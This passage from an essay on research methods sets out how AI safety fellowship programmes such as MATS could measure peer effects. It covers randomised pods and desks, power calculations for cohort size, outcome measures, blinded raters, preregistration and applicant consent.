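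Existing records can sometimes replace a lottery. In *Peer Effects in Labor Market Training*, Unterhofer (2022) studied courses for jobseekers in Germany, the shorter of which lasted about as long as a fellowship. She compared successive courses from the same provider, whose participants varied partly by chance. In ordinary vocational courses, participants whose peers were one standard deviation more employable worked 13 to 16 more days over five years (less than 1% of that time) and earned 4–7% more. No fellowship has records like hers, which covered everyone who took publicly funded training between 2007 and 2012 and so let her detect such small differences.

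### Testing whether information spreads

A fellowship needs far fewer people to study whether fellows pass on useful information than to study whether they improve one another's research, because the first effect can be as large as the 30 percentage points found in Nanchang.

A fellowship could copy that experiment with 20 pods of six. It could tell half the members of ten pods about a small travel grant, tell nobody in the other ten, and compare how often the fellows it hadn't told applied in each group. The smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 30 percentage points, or slightly more if podmates tend to make similar choices anyway.

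The choice of who goes in which pod can greatly affect whether an experiment of this kind detects an effect. *Randomization Inference for Composite Experiments with Spillovers and Peer Effects* (2021) simulated 300 people in small groups, some of whom received a treatment. With groups of six, a computer-optimised design always detected one effect, while the best of three simpler designs detected it less than 30% of the time.

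### Each cohort is one observation

None of these experiments varies the size of the cohort. If a programme admits 120 people instead of 60, all 120 experience the larger cohort, along with that season's mentors, staff and research trends. A study of cohort size therefore gets only one observation from each cohort, however many fellows it contains.

Suppose a programme alternates between cohorts of 60 and 120 and keeps the number of fellows per mentor constant. Suppose too that cohorts' average output would vary by 0.1 SD even if they were all the same size. The programme would need about 70 cohorts to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 SD between large and small cohorts, which would take more than 23 years at three cohorts a year.

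Ten programmes running two cohorts a year each could measure peer effects in three and a half years. They would have to agree to measure the same outcomes and set each cohort's size by lottery, since a programme that expands whenever it has strong applicants will make large cohorts look better than they are. Most programmes are also much smaller than MATS. Thomas-Walters puts cohort sizes at 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, another training programme. Doubling LASR's cohorts would show the effect of growing from about 15 people to 30, where extra peers may matter more than they do between 60 and 120.

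A programme could also randomly assign 30 of its 120 fellows to one office and 90 to another, so that both groups had the same admissions process and season. But each office would still be only one observation, and one might have a better manager, so the programme would have to repeat the experiment many times and swap which office was larger.

A more practical experiment keeps the cohort the same and varies how many people each fellow meets. In the first two weeks, organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the fellows short introductions to 40 peers each, and the other half short introductions to ten. If those who met 40 didn't find more collaborators, it would be hard to argue that they needed a larger cohort. With 120 fellows, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 potential collaborators per fellow, if the numbers they report vary as much as they did at MATS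 in summer 2023.

### What to record, and when

The same few measurements would serve all of these studies.

| Time | What to record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Test scores, past papers, existing contacts and consent | Application form |
| Weeks 4 and 12 | Who changed what the fellow did, and how | Short survey |
| End of the programme | Quality of the fellow's research | Two outside raters |
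| 18 months after the admission decision | Full-time work on AI safety, papers and their coauthors | Public records |
| Three years after the decision | Organisations founded and influential papers | Public records |

For experiments with pods or desks, the main outcome should be the quality of the research at the end of the fellowship, because getting a job depends on too many other things. Raters should see the work without names and shouldn't know which pod its author was in. Mentors can't be blinded, and their scores seem to show a halo effect. If half of the variation in one rater's scores is noise, the experiment needs twice as many fellows as it would with perfect ratings. Averaging the scores of two independent raters reduces that to one and a half times as many.

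When podmates write a paper together, organisers should divide the credit between them rather than counting it in full for each. They should also report joint papers separately, since new collaborations are one of the benefits they hope to find.

The programme should publish its main outcome, planned comparison and rules for missing data before anyone sees the results. If it tests five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and nothing has any effect, it has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Public registration also makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. One commenter on the audit worried that a programme could analyse its own applicants privately and share the data only if it liked the answer.

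Applicants supplied their scores and work samples only to get a place. Thomas-Walters says programmes need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification to use this data in a study, and should remove names before the analysis. For future rounds, she recommends a consent box on the application form. Applicants would fill it in before they know the decision, so their consent can't depend on whether they got in. The form should also say that the programme may assign desks, pods or rooms by lottery.

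### Measurements worth taking anyway

A single programme can start measuring peer effects without partners or a large budget. If it assigns desks, it can do so by lottery and keep the seating list. It can also save every mentor's ranking of applicants, including those who narrowly missed a place. One cohort's data will be too imprecise alone, but organisers can combine the records of ten cohorts if each ran its lottery at the time, since they can't randomise seating afterwards.

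Recording who talks to whom takes more effort. Comola and colleagues suggest applying their test for peer influence to pilot data before paying to collect such detailed records on a larger scale. With only one cohort, though, a negative result would be weak evidence that peers don't matter.

The most useful measure for the effort may be one MATS has already used, the number of potential collaborators each fellow gained. In a cohort of 120, this number should be about twice the earlier five or six if it had been limited by a shortage of suitable people, and about the same if it had been limited by fellows' time. If answers vary as much as they did in summer 2023, the difference between a cohort of 60 and one of 120 would have a margin of error of about two people, so one survey could distinguish these possibilities. MATS would have to ask the question in the same way at the start and end,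 and count contacts inside the cohort separately from those outside it. A longer programme or better introductions could also raise the number, so a result near twelve would need further checking. A result near five would be hard to reconcile with the idea that fellows in the smaller cohorts had run out of people to meet.
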